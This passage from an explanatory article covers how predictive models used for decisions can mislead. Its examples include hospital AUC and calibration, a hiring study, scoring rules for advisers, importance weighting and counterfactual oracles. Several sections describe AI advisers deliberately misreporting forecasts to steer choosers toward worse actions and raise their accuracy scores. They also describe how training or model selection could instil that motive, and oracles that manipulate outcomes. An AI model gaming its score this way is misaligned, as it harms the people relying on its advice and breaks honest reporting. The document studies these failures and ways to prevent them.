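| Slow-growing | 70% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| All patients | 60% | 45% | 60% | 47.5% |

Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.73 under the new one because the patients with poor forecasts now do even worse.

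The hospital had treated everyone, so no hidden confounder affected who received treatment, and the model's forecasts were correct about what would happen with radiotherapy. But the record included no untreated patients, and the hospital used forecasts of survival under treatment to judge how much each patient would lose without radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out what a rising AUC means in their simple setting, where the past policy was to treat either everyone or no one. Suppose the treatment helps patients with good and poor forecasts alike, but the hospital now gives it only to those with good forecasts. The AUC then stays the same or rises under either past policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a rise accompanies harm, because patients with poor forecasts lose a useful treatment. If it used to treat no one, a rise accompanies a benefit, because patients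 with good forecasts gain one. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the historical data.

In their simulations, the researchers included only treatments that help on average, because regulators seldom approve others. Even so, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations contain no patient data and can't show how many hospitals use such a model.

Another common check is whether the model is calibrated, so that, for example, half of the patients given a 50% forecast survive. This check would have revealed the problem in the example, where only 25% of the patients with a 50% forecast survive under the new policy. But a model that greatly improves care also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed anyone's chances, because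 treatments either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. So a loss of calibration after deployment can mean that the model helped patients or harmed them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) uses another illustrative case to describe how the harm might persist. ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is scarce, so a hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts certain patients who have had stem-cell transplants below that threshold. Without ECMO, more of them may die, which appears to confirm the forecast. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

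Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is better, but other things may also have changed. They prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial measures whether the advice helps patients overall, but it wouldn't by itself show whether each forecast is causally correct.

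### Real records from a hiring process

The most detailed figures come from recruitment. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications made to a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

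Li and colleagues trained two models on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 and let them choose among later applicants. Both models started with the same forecasts of the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. One always picked the applicants with the highest forecasts. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had equal forecasts, it picked the one whose background was less common in the data. After every 100 applicants, each model learned from the outcomes of its own picks.

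| | Recruiters | Model without exploration | Model with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, among those selected for interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |
| Black or Hispanic, among those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

The recruiters' 10% hiring rate is a count, but the other two rates are estimates because many of the applicants the models picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues used the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed to infer those applicants' chances of being hired, giving more weight to the kinds of people recruiters seldom chose.

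That inference needs the two conditions of the previous section, and this company's procedures made it possible to test one of them, the absence of hidden confounders. A hidden confounder here would be something useful that recruiters saw in a CV but that was missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been using valuable private information, the stricter ones should have ended up with better interviewees. Their interviewees were about as good as those of the lenient recruiters and, if anything, slightly worse. On the other condition, support, Li and colleagues estimated that every applicant the models picked had some chance of being chosen by a recruiter.

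The recruiters' private information seems to have made forecasts drift little from causal effects at this company. That may not hold elsewhere, because these recruiters never met the applicants and saw little information that the researchers didn't have.

The two models would go on to learn different things. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, and the model without exploration gave them 4.2% of its interviews. If its forecasts for some of them were too low, it would collect few results that could correct those forecasts, as with the company that dropped its unlucky supplier. The exploring model selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants, and their share of its interviews did not trend downward over the 16 months. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the results were good enough not to lower the model's forecasts.

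But Li and colleagues did not observe a wrong forecast being corrected, and they saw no evidence that either model learned much during the period. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was five points lower overall, perhaps because it tried weaker candidates early on, but the two rates were essentially equal by the end. The estimates are noisy, and the difference between the models was never statistically significant. In an extension with simulated changes in applicants' prospects, Li and colleagues found that exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

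The models could also learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from those five. It chose applicants by a formula rather than a random draw, so there were no known selection probabilities for checking the forecasts afterwards. The outcome was whether the company hired the applicant, which depends partly on the interviewers' prejudices. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a rating of their later job performance.

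## Why might an adviser that is scored for accuracy misreport?

The advisers discussed so far went wrong because they lacked data. An adviser that knows exactly what each action would cause can still earn a better accuracy score by misreporting, because its forecasts influence which action the chooser takes, and some actions have more predictable outcomes than others.

### A kettle and a toaster

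*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) gives the standard example, which Boeken and colleagues work out for the Brier score. To illustrate, a company might choose between launching a kettle, which has a 50% chance of success, and a toaster, which has a 25% chance. It launches the product with the higher forecast, and the adviser is scored only on that forecast. The score is the negative of the Brier penalty, so higher scores are better.

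| Forecast for kettle | Forecast for toaster | Company launches | Adviser's expected score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Kettle | −0.25 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Toaster | −0.19 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | Toaster | −0.26 | 25% |

When the adviser understates the kettle's prospects, it improves its score and halves the company's chance of success. An auditor would not notice, because products with a forecast of 25% do succeed 25% of the time, and the kettle, whose forecast is false, never goes on sale. Overstating the toaster's prospects, as in the last row, lowers the adviser's score because the company then launches the toaster and sees how it does.

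An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected score of −q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.5 and rises to zero when the outcome is certain. So the adviser gains by steering the company to the worse product whenever the two true chances of success add up to less than 100%. It would even gain by steering the company from a product with a 90% chance of success to one with a 5% chance, since near-certain failure is easier to predict than likely success. Changing the scoring rule makes little difference. In the kettle example, the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives −0.69 for the honest report and −0.56 for the misreport.

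Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the adviser gives a single forecast, it gets the best expected score by reporting exactly 70%, because that is the closest it can get to the 90% death rate without triggering extra care. If it is asked for a forecast for each action, it can still gain by misreporting. It can report 90% without extra care and a higher figure with it, so that the patients don't get extra care. Its expected Brier penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts.

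*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for single forecasts, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the difference as small as desired, but no rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

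### Two impossibility results

Othman and Sandholm proved that the kettle problem has no general solution for a single adviser if the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike regardless of the chooser's preferences. When the chooser always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can both penalise every error about the action taken and make honesty the adviser's best policy in every case. The chooser therefore can't count on getting the best action.

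An asymmetric rule, such as one with a bonus for success, can do better. But Boeken and colleagues show that no rule can give the adviser a positive reason to be honest about the actions it expects the chooser to reject, because those forecasts can affect its score only by changing which action the chooser takes.

Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers choosers who may respond to forecasts in any way. It concerns ordinary scoring rules, applied to the forecast for the action taken, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict can score better than a perfect forecast of one that is hard to predict. They prove that for any such rule there is some situation in which the best-scoring forecasts are wrong even about actions the chooser takes.

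In the proof's example, the company launches the kettle nine times in ten if the forecasts are exactly 0.50 for the kettle and 0.25 for the toaster. For any other pair of forecasts, it launches the toaster nine times in ten. An adviser that honestly reports 0.50 and 0.25 has an expected score of about −0.24. If it instead reports 0.26 for the toaster, the error barely lowers its score, but the company becomes more likely to launch the toaster, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.19.

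No company would choose this way on purpose, so the theorem is a warning about the worst case. It does show that random choice alone is no cure, because both products have a positive propensity in this example and the adviser still misreports. (Random choice works when the chooser also weights the scores, as the next section explains.)

### How an AI could acquire the motive

Ordinary training doesn't reward this kind of steering. It adjusts a model in small steps to fit recorded outcomes and takes the choice of action as given. When the company launches the toaster, training moves the model's forecast for the toaster towards what happened, but doesn't reward the model for having kept the kettle off the market. Hudson lists four ways an AI might come to steer choices anyway.

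The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. A simple statistical model can't do this, but an AI that reasons at length before answering could. Whether it would depends partly on when its training rewards it, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is an accuracy score calculated after the chooser has acted on the forecasts, training will favour making the kettle look worse than the model expects it to be. Training won't favour this if the questions come from old cases that the model's forecasts could not influence.

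Selecting among models can have the same effect, even if the models do no reasoning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a model behaves as if it weren't there, and warn that changing the training method can reveal it. They found that population-based training, which trains many models side by side and copies the best performers, can lead to high rates of failure. A company does something similar if it tries several advisers and keeps the one with the best live accuracy. One adviser might underrate the kettle because of an unlucky start, like the program that dropped the better supplier. It would score −0.19 against −0.25 for its accurate rivals, so the company would keep it. For simple models, this is probably the most likely route to misreporting, because it requires only an accidental error and a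 routine comparison of scores.

A third possibility is that a model trained only on historical data learns to aim for the best score instead of the truth, and so could misreport in live use. Both aims lead to the same forecasts on old cases, so nobody can tell from the data which one the model has acquired. This matters only for models capable enough to have something like an aim, and it is hard to say how likely those models are to acquire the wrong one.

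In Hudson's last route, developers might build powerful models without gradient-based updating, the step-by-step adjustment described above. This is unlikely for now, since leading models still depend on gradient-based updating.

### Paying the adviser by results

The adviser in the kettle example has no stake in whether the product succeeds. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an adviser that does. An expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the client follows the recommendation. The paper proves that, apart from some special cases, every payment scheme under which the expert does best by being honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project.

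Suppose one share pays $1 if the launched product succeeds and nothing if it fails. The company sells the share in tiny slices, at a price that rises from zero to $1 per share. An adviser that puts the chance of success at q buys slices until the price reaches q, so the amount it buys reveals its forecast. It expects to receive q² and pays q²/2, which leaves an expected profit of q²/2. That comes to 12.5 cents for the kettle and about 3 cents for the toaster, so the adviser recommends the kettle.

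When the outcome is either success or failure, this scheme is equivalent to the Brier score plus a bonus of one point for every success. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then −(p − y)² + y = 2py − p², which is twice the adviser's profit on the shares. The Brier score alone treats success and failure symmetrically, and the bonus tilts the total in favor of success.

Shares reveal less when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the client can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about which action is best and how much utility to expect from it, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the client. A company could learn its expected profit this way, but it could not also reward an honest forecast of the chance of a ruinous loss. Any such reward would favour predictable actions. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely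 outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. A version of the Brier score in which 1 is perfect would give the expert 1 for recommending the bad action and 0.1 for recommending the best one.

Boeken and colleagues get past this limit, in their Theorem 4, by assuming that the actions are never nearly tied. Utility and accuracy are both measured from 0 to 1, and the chooser knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. The adviser receives

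utility of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score for the action taken.

The accuracy part adds at most Δ to the adviser's total score, so it can't make up for steering the chooser to a worse action. Once the chooser is set to take the best action, the accuracy part gives the adviser a reason to report all the probabilities for that action correctly. In the kettle example, with Δ = 0.2 and an accuracy score of one minus the Brier penalty, an honest adviser scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one that talks down the kettle scores 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.41.

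Boeken and colleagues suggest that a chooser might know of such a gap when deciding on a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. Overestimating the gap does limited damage, because the adviser never gains by steering the chooser towards an action that is worse by more than Δ. A small Δ is therefore the cautious choice, although it leaves little reward for accuracy.

Both schemes require the chooser to put a number on how good the outcome was. This is easy if the aim is profit, but harder for a hospital that cares about survival, pain and fairness. Hudson adds that payment by results can fail when the outcome changes what the chooser wants or is able to report. For example, if the adviser's reward depends on patients' satisfaction ratings, it is rewarded for any advice that raises them, even if the patients are no better off. Payment by results also gives the AI a stake in the outcome,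 which the designers of disinterested predictors such as Scientist AI are trying to avoid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so the client must forbid short-selling, or betting against the project's shares. The client also cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as prediction markets do. Under a scheme that strictly rewards honesty, even an expert whose information proves worthless can expect to be paid.

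### Making advisers compete

Hudson's own remedy is to use at least two advisers and score each one relative to the others. An adviser receives its accuracy score minus the average of the other advisers' scores, so the scores always add up to zero. With two advisers and the Brier score, the first adviser's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the launched product and q is its true chance of success. The term q(1 − q), which made predictable products attractive, appears in both advisers' scores and cancels out.

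The company also needs a rule for disagreements, and in Hudson's main version it believes the more favourable forecast for each product. If both advisers are honest, each expects a score of zero. If both instead give the kettle 0.20, the company launches the toaster and each still expects zero. But either adviser could then switch to the true figure of 0.50, get the kettle launched and gain 0.3² = 0.09 at the other's expense. An adviser that exaggerates the toaster's prospects by giving it 0.60 gets it launched, but loses 0.35² = 0.1225 to an honest rival.

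The general proof follows the same steps. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson first shows that every adviser expects a score of zero in any equilibrium. If some forecast made an action look better than the best action really is, the company would take an overrated action. Another adviser could then report the truth about that action without changing the company's choice, and score above zero. If some adviser underrated the best action, another could report the truth about it, get it chosen and score above zero. Neither case can be an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the company always takes the best action and has an honest forecast for it.

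The company can also handle disagreement by picking an adviser at random and following its forecasts. Averaging the forecasts works too if there are two advisers and the company's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because the advisers might all underrate the best action so badly that no single adviser could get the company to choose it by changing its own forecast.

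These rules give the advisers no reason to misreport on rejected actions, but little reason to be exact about them. A wildly wrong forecast is risky, because a rival might get that action chosen and profit from the error. Hudson describes a rule that rewards honesty about every action, under which the chooser always takes an action the advisers disagree about, if there is one. In practice, the slightest noise in the forecasts would make the choice arbitrary. (Some random choice among acceptable actions works better, as a later section explains.)

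Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result. The right incentives are therefore unlikely to arise unless developers build them in.

Vague descriptions of actions can undermine any of this. Suppose someone asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, but not which dish to order. By predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, the adviser might lead them to order something cheap. The forecast then affects the outcome other than through the choice of restaurant, as when a confident forecast makes engineers careless. Describing actions in more detail prevents this but creates many more options. Hudson shows that the chooser can repeatedly divide the options in half and ask which half would lead to the better result, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand actions.

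### What the competition assumes

The proof holds only if every adviser knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second adviser is badly informed, and gives the kettle a 30% chance and the toaster no chance at all. If the first adviser is honest, the company launches the kettle and the first adviser gains 0.2² = 0.04. If it instead reports 30% for the kettle and 31% for the toaster, the company launches the toaster. The first adviser then gains 0.25² − 0.06² ≈ 0.059, because the second adviser's forecast is further from the truth for the toaster than for the kettle. An adviser with better information can thus raise its score by steering the company toward the product where its information advantage is greatest.

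Two copies of one model would have nearly equal knowledge, and Hudson considers the assumption less worrying in that case. But copies raise another difficulty, because the proof treats the rival's forecast as fixed. If a model expected its copy to match any misreport it made, it would expect a score of zero whatever it said and would have no reason to be honest.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight facts about each case. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated chooser favoured actions whose forecasts scored best on a randomly generated utility function, but gave every action some chance of being chosen.

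To produce manipulation, Hudson counted the model's influence on the choice when calculating each training step. Hudson trained one group of models this way on their own accuracy. Two other groups had zero-sum scores. In one, each model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of a model to get two slightly different forecasts, which then competed.

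The models without competition became the most accurate about the actions the chooser took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the chooser's utility levelled off early. The errors were self-reinforcing, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping that action from being chosen. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy kept improving and the chooser ended up with higher utility.

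In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the credit for influencing the choice, which is similar to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation about as much as competition between identical copies did. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get the disputed action chosen.

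These results show that zero-sum scoring can suppress manipulation in a simple setting. They don't show how likely manipulation is to arise by any of the four routes, because Hudson built the manipulation in. The competing forecasts also came from a single model, so the experiments did not test advisers with very different information. The chooser in the main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they did not test the proof's claim about a chooser who never acts at random. However, Hudson found similar results when the chooser ignored the worse half of the actions.

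### Forecasting something the choice can't affect

A chooser can also avoid the problem by scoring forecasts of something it will see whatever it decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, imagine a company with two new product lines and private evidence about how well one of them would do. The company asks its advisers to forecast that evidence and scores them against it. The advisers can't improve their scores by influencing the launch decision, so the company can launch the product that looks best.

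The company then has to convert the forecasts into chances of success. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the private evidence is favourable two times in three for a product that would succeed and one time in three for a product that would fail. An adviser that gives a product a chance q of success should therefore forecast favourable evidence with probability

(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

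That is 0.50 for the kettle and about 0.42 for the toaster. A company that knows the formula can work backwards from these numbers to 50% and 25%. The advisers report in turn, and each one's reward depends on how much it improves on the previous forecast.

If the company has no evidence of its own, it can give one adviser a share of the profits in exchange for evidence, then score the other advisers against that evidence. It can also question two advisers separately and reward them for agreeing, using earlier tasks to penalize agreement that doesn't depend on their evidence. In both cases, it has to prevent collusion between the advisers who supply the evidence and those who forecast it.

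The method depends on good proxies. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that each participant's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the product's true quality. If the company and its adviser rely on the same trade magazine, the adviser can score well by repeating the magazine's mistakes. The proxy must also be closely related to what the chooser cares about. A panel of testers might tell a company whether people like its kettle, but not whether they will pay for it.

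In the simulations, three advisers and a chooser learned over millions of rounds to pick between two actions. The chooser's decisions became as good as those of a statistical model with access to everyone's evidence. Wang and Pfeiffer made all the evidence independent and did not test the method on people or on more complicated decisions.

### An honest adviser can still be wrong

All these remedies reward an adviser for reporting what it knows, but they don't help it learn what an untried action would do. In the earlier supplier example, the cautious adviser sincerely reports a 20% chance that the new supplier will deliver on time, when the true chance is 60%. It would still recommend the old supplier even if it had a share in the company's profits. Two competing advisers with the same records would both report 20%, and neither could gain by saying 60% unless it knew better.

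A proxy might help, since the company could inspect the new supplier's warehouse without placing an order. But it would need to know how inspection results relate to punctual deliveries. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the chooser had to learn how evidence related to success, which it did by choosing actions at random and seeing which succeeded.

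## How do random choice and importance weighting make forecasts causal?

Random choice supplies the missing data because the chooser then tries every action occasionally. It can also remove the adviser's motive to misreport, but only if the chooser corrects the scores for how likely each action was. The standard correction is importance weighting, which divides the adviser's score by the propensity of the action the chooser took.

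### Why the propensities cancel

Suppose an adviser gives a forecast p_a for each action a. The chooser reads the forecasts, sets a propensity π(a) for every action, and lets a random draw pick one. It sees the outcome y and works out the score s(p_a, y) under a proper scoring rule, but credits the adviser with s(p_a, y)/π(a). To get the adviser's expected total, multiply each possible credit by its probability and add up:

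Σ_a π(a) · Σ_y P(y | do(a)) · s(p_a, y)/π(a) = Σ_a Σ_y P(y | do(a)) · s(p_a, y)

In the expected score, each action's propensity appears once as the chance of taking the action and once as the divisor, so it cancels. This leaves the sum of the expected scores that the forecasts would earn if the chooser imposed each action in turn. If the chooser takes an action one time in a hundred, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100 on that occasion, which makes up for the 99 times when nobody could check the forecast. Although the adviser's forecasts still affect what the chooser does, they no longer affect how much each forecast counts on average, so the adviser does best by reporting the interventional probability for every action.

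Suppose the kettle has a 50% chance of success and the toaster has 25%. The company launches the product with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time.

| | Honest: kettle 0.50, toaster 0.25 | Misreport: kettle 0.20, toaster 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual launch | Kettle | Toaster |
| Expected Brier score, no weights | −0.244 | −0.203 |
| Expected Brier score, weighted | −0.4375 | −0.5275 |

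With importance weights, the expected score for honest forecasts is −0.25 for the kettle plus −0.1875 for the toaster. The misreport lowers the kettle's part to −0.34 and doesn't change the toaster's. Neither total depends on the propensities, as long as both propensities are above zero. Without the weights, this misreport raises the expected score unless the company launches the less favoured product at least 29% of the time.

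Boeken and colleagues construct a worse case. Their chooser picks at random a third of the time. Otherwise it launches the kettle, unless the kettle's forecast is 0.4 or lower and the toaster's is 0.4 or higher. Without weights, an honest adviser expects a score of about −0.24, while one that reports 0.4 for both products, which is wrong in each case, expects about −0.22. With weights, the honest adviser does better, expecting −0.4375 against −0.47 for the one that misreports.

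The method also works when several advisers speak in turn and each is rewarded for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), give the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees about B. If the manager hires the developer with the better forecast, an honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert has not improved. The expert does better to lower B's forecast to, say, 65%, so that the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast. Under the Brier score, that reward averages 0.01. With random choice and importance weighting, the expert can expect the 0.01 without misreporting B's chance, and lowering B's forecast to 65% reduces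 the expected reward by 0.0225.

### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues use this construction to prove that if the chooser's rule has full support, some way of scoring makes honesty the single best policy. The other half of their main theorem is that no way of scoring does this without full support.

To prove that half, suppose that for some set of forecasts the chooser never takes action k, and that two advisers agree about everything except k. Because k is never taken, any report earns both advisers the same expected score, so the best report for one is also the best for the other. That report can't be honest for both, because their beliefs about k differ.

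For smooth scoring rules, dividing by the propensity is also nearly the only method. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues show that every scheme of this kind has one part that depends only on the forecasts and another that depends on the action and its outcome, and that the chooser must divide the second part by the propensity. They compare the chooser to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those rarely marked.

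The theorem covers schemes that work whatever forecasts others make later. With a single adviser, the chooser may rule out an action after certain forecasts. This exception is small, because each such forecast has another arbitrarily close to it after which every action must have some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has any practical use.

The chooser can set the propensities after reading the forecasts instead of announcing them beforehand, provided the adviser trusts it to keep them all above zero and to weight the scores accordingly. A program that makes the random draw itself is easier to trust than a human chooser. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who says she will sometimes hire the slower developer is not credible, because when the time comes she would rather have the faster one.

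### Advisers that learn from weighted scores

The theorem describes advisers that already know how to get the best score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated advisers that had to learn this by trial and error. The chooser picked one of two urns, preferring an urn with two-thirds red balls to one with one-third. Each adviser drew a ball from an urn, saw its colour and revised the previous adviser's forecasts. The chooser took the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided the scores by those probabilities.

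The advisers' forecasts became almost as accurate as a correct calculation from all the balls. Wang and Pfeiffer tried groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 advisers, and each group ended up about as accurate as a single adviser that saw every ball.

When the chooser always took the urn with the higher forecast, most single advisers still learned to be accurate, but others learned to lower their forecast for one urn whenever they drew a red ball from the other, so that the chooser would take the urn they had information about. With three advisers, the first exaggerated the prospects of both urns and earned much more than the other two, who corrected most of the exaggeration. The final forecasts were accurate, and the choices were about as good as under random choice.

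A bad incentive does not always produce bad forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that an adviser that learns by small adjustments would have trouble learning to misreport in this way, because lowering a forecast slightly doesn't help it unless the choice changes. An adviser that plans ahead would not have this problem. The simulations also had no hidden confounder, because the chooser gave the first adviser its starting forecasts for the urns and learned everything else from the advisers.

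### Three ways to score one coin

The problem is harder when the chooser has private information, and the trick coin from the Manifold market can be used to test this case. There is a 0.59 probability that coin B always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. This time the chooser knows which kind it is and the adviser doesn't. The chooser flips B if it is a heads coin and otherwise flips coin A, which lands heads 60% of the time. In a share ε of the rounds, the chooser instead ignores what it knows and picks A or B with equal probability.

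With ε at 20%, a thousand rounds turn out like this on average:

| | B is a heads coin | B is a tails coin |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 590 | 410 |
| Chooser picks B deliberately | 472 | 0 |
| Chooser picks B at random | 59 | 41 |
| Propensity of B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Picks divided by propensity | 590 | 410 |

Pooled scoring treats all 572 flips of B alike. Of these, 531 come up heads, so the forecast with the best average score is 0.93. Scoring only the random rounds leaves 100 flips, 59 of them heads, so the best forecast is 0.59. Importance weighting uses all 572 flips, but counts each flip of a heads coin as 1/0.9 flips and each flip of a tails coin as 1/0.1. The weighted counts match the original 590 heads coins and 410 tails coins, so the best forecast is again 0.59.

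| Best-scoring forecast for B | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scoring | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Random rounds only | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Importance weighting | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Weighting works here even though the chooser's knowledge is a hidden confounder. Write u for what the chooser knows and π(a | u) for the propensity given that knowledge. The expected total is

Σ_u P(u) Σ_a π(a | u) Σ_y P(y | do(a), u) · s(p_a, y)/π(a | u),

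and the propensities cancel for each u separately. What is left is an average over u as it occurs in all rounds, not just in the rounds where the chooser liked the look of a.

This holds only if the chooser divides each score by the propensity that applied in that round given what the chooser knew, either 0.9 or 0.1. The chooser picks B in 57.2% of all rounds, but dividing every score by 0.572 would scale them all equally and leave the best forecast at 0.93.

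Scoring only the random rounds is a close relative of weighting. When B is a heads coin, 59 of the 531 flips come from a random draw, or one in nine. When B is a tails coin, all 41 do. Those fractions are in the same proportion as 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. So throwing away the deliberate rounds has the same average effect as weighting them, apart from a constant factor. It needs no record of what the chooser knew, only of which rounds were random, but it discards most of the data. (How much each method's scores vary is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

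### The case that a little randomness changes nothing

Critics of decision markets have argued that small exploration rates can't rescue them. Their reasoning starts from how strongly a decision signals the state of the world. If a market approves a policy in a share a of good times, and decides a share ε of all cases by a coin flip, the policy's approval rate in good times becomes

(1 − ε)a + ε/2.

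The flips therefore move the approval rate towards one half by only a fraction ε of the distance, so nearly all of the signal remains when ε is 5%.

This is correct for pooled scoring, and the remaining bias is large. In the bronze bull example, the statue appeared to add 28 points to national welfare when it actually subtracted 2. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip reduces the apparent benefit only to 26.5 points. The bull would look harmful only if coin flips decided more than 93% of cases. The bias is even worse in the coin example, where pooled forecasts rank B above A unless about 98% of the rounds are random.

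But Chen and colleagues' theorem does not prescribe pooled scoring. If the organiser settles bets only on the coin-flip cases, or divides the payments by the propensities, the bull's figures become 73 points of welfare with approval and 75 without, at any exploration rate above zero. The formula shows that random choice changes the mixture of cases very little. Weights correct the mixture afterwards, so the only drawback of a small random share is noisier estimates.

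The criticism does apply to a market that adds a few random decisions and otherwise pays out as before. It also applies to Hanson's suggestion of randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would have adopted. Proposals that the market would have rejected would still have no chance of adoption, so the rule lacks full support, and weights can't correct for that.

When bets settle only on random rounds, traders gain or lose nothing on the deliberate ones, so the chooser can follow the prices in every deliberate round without changing what a bet is worth. This counters some critics' stronger claim that no scheme can produce causal forecasts that people then act on. They argue that once decision-makers respond to prices predictably, traders will allow for the response, and prices will again reflect what follows a decision rather than what it causes. A bet's value could still change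 if the forecast influenced the outcome other than through the action, for example if a confident forecast made engineers careless.

### An oracle scored when nobody reads its answer

AI safety researchers arrived at something similar from a different worry. An oracle AI that aims to be right might give an answer that makes itself come true. If it ended every session before anyone saw its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also be useless. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) sets out, avoids both problems. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later checks it against what happened and rewards the oracle. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward at all. In symbols, the reward is

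R′ = I_E · R,

where I_E is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point in terms of a causal diagram: the actual world, in which people read the answer, no longer has any influence on the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that world.

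This is random-round scoring in which the draw decides whether anyone hears the advice, and the oracle forecasts what happens if no one does. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle would correctly forecast many cases, the government would read the forecast and impose distancing, and the oracle would not be penalized when cases stayed low. This suits warnings, which people would like to prove false, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes. But the government can't learn from such a forecast whether distancing works better than closing schools. To allow that comparison, the draw has to choose among the candidate actions as well as hide the forecasts.

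Hiding one oracle's answer is also not enough if there are several oracles. Suppose two companies run such oracles on the same market and hide their answers on different days. On the days when one oracle earns its reward, people are still reading the other's answers, so each could learn to predict outcomes that the other influences. A shared random draw that hides both answers at once would prevent this. The design also assumes that an oracle cares only about its reward for the current question, and not about what people do with its answers later.

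*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning. No real answers have to go unread, but the forecast then depends on that model being right about a situation that never arises.

### Can deep pockets buy the decision?

A second objection is that if a market settles bets only on random rounds, people with a stake in the decision could manipulate prices at little risk, because the organiser cancels nearly all the bets.

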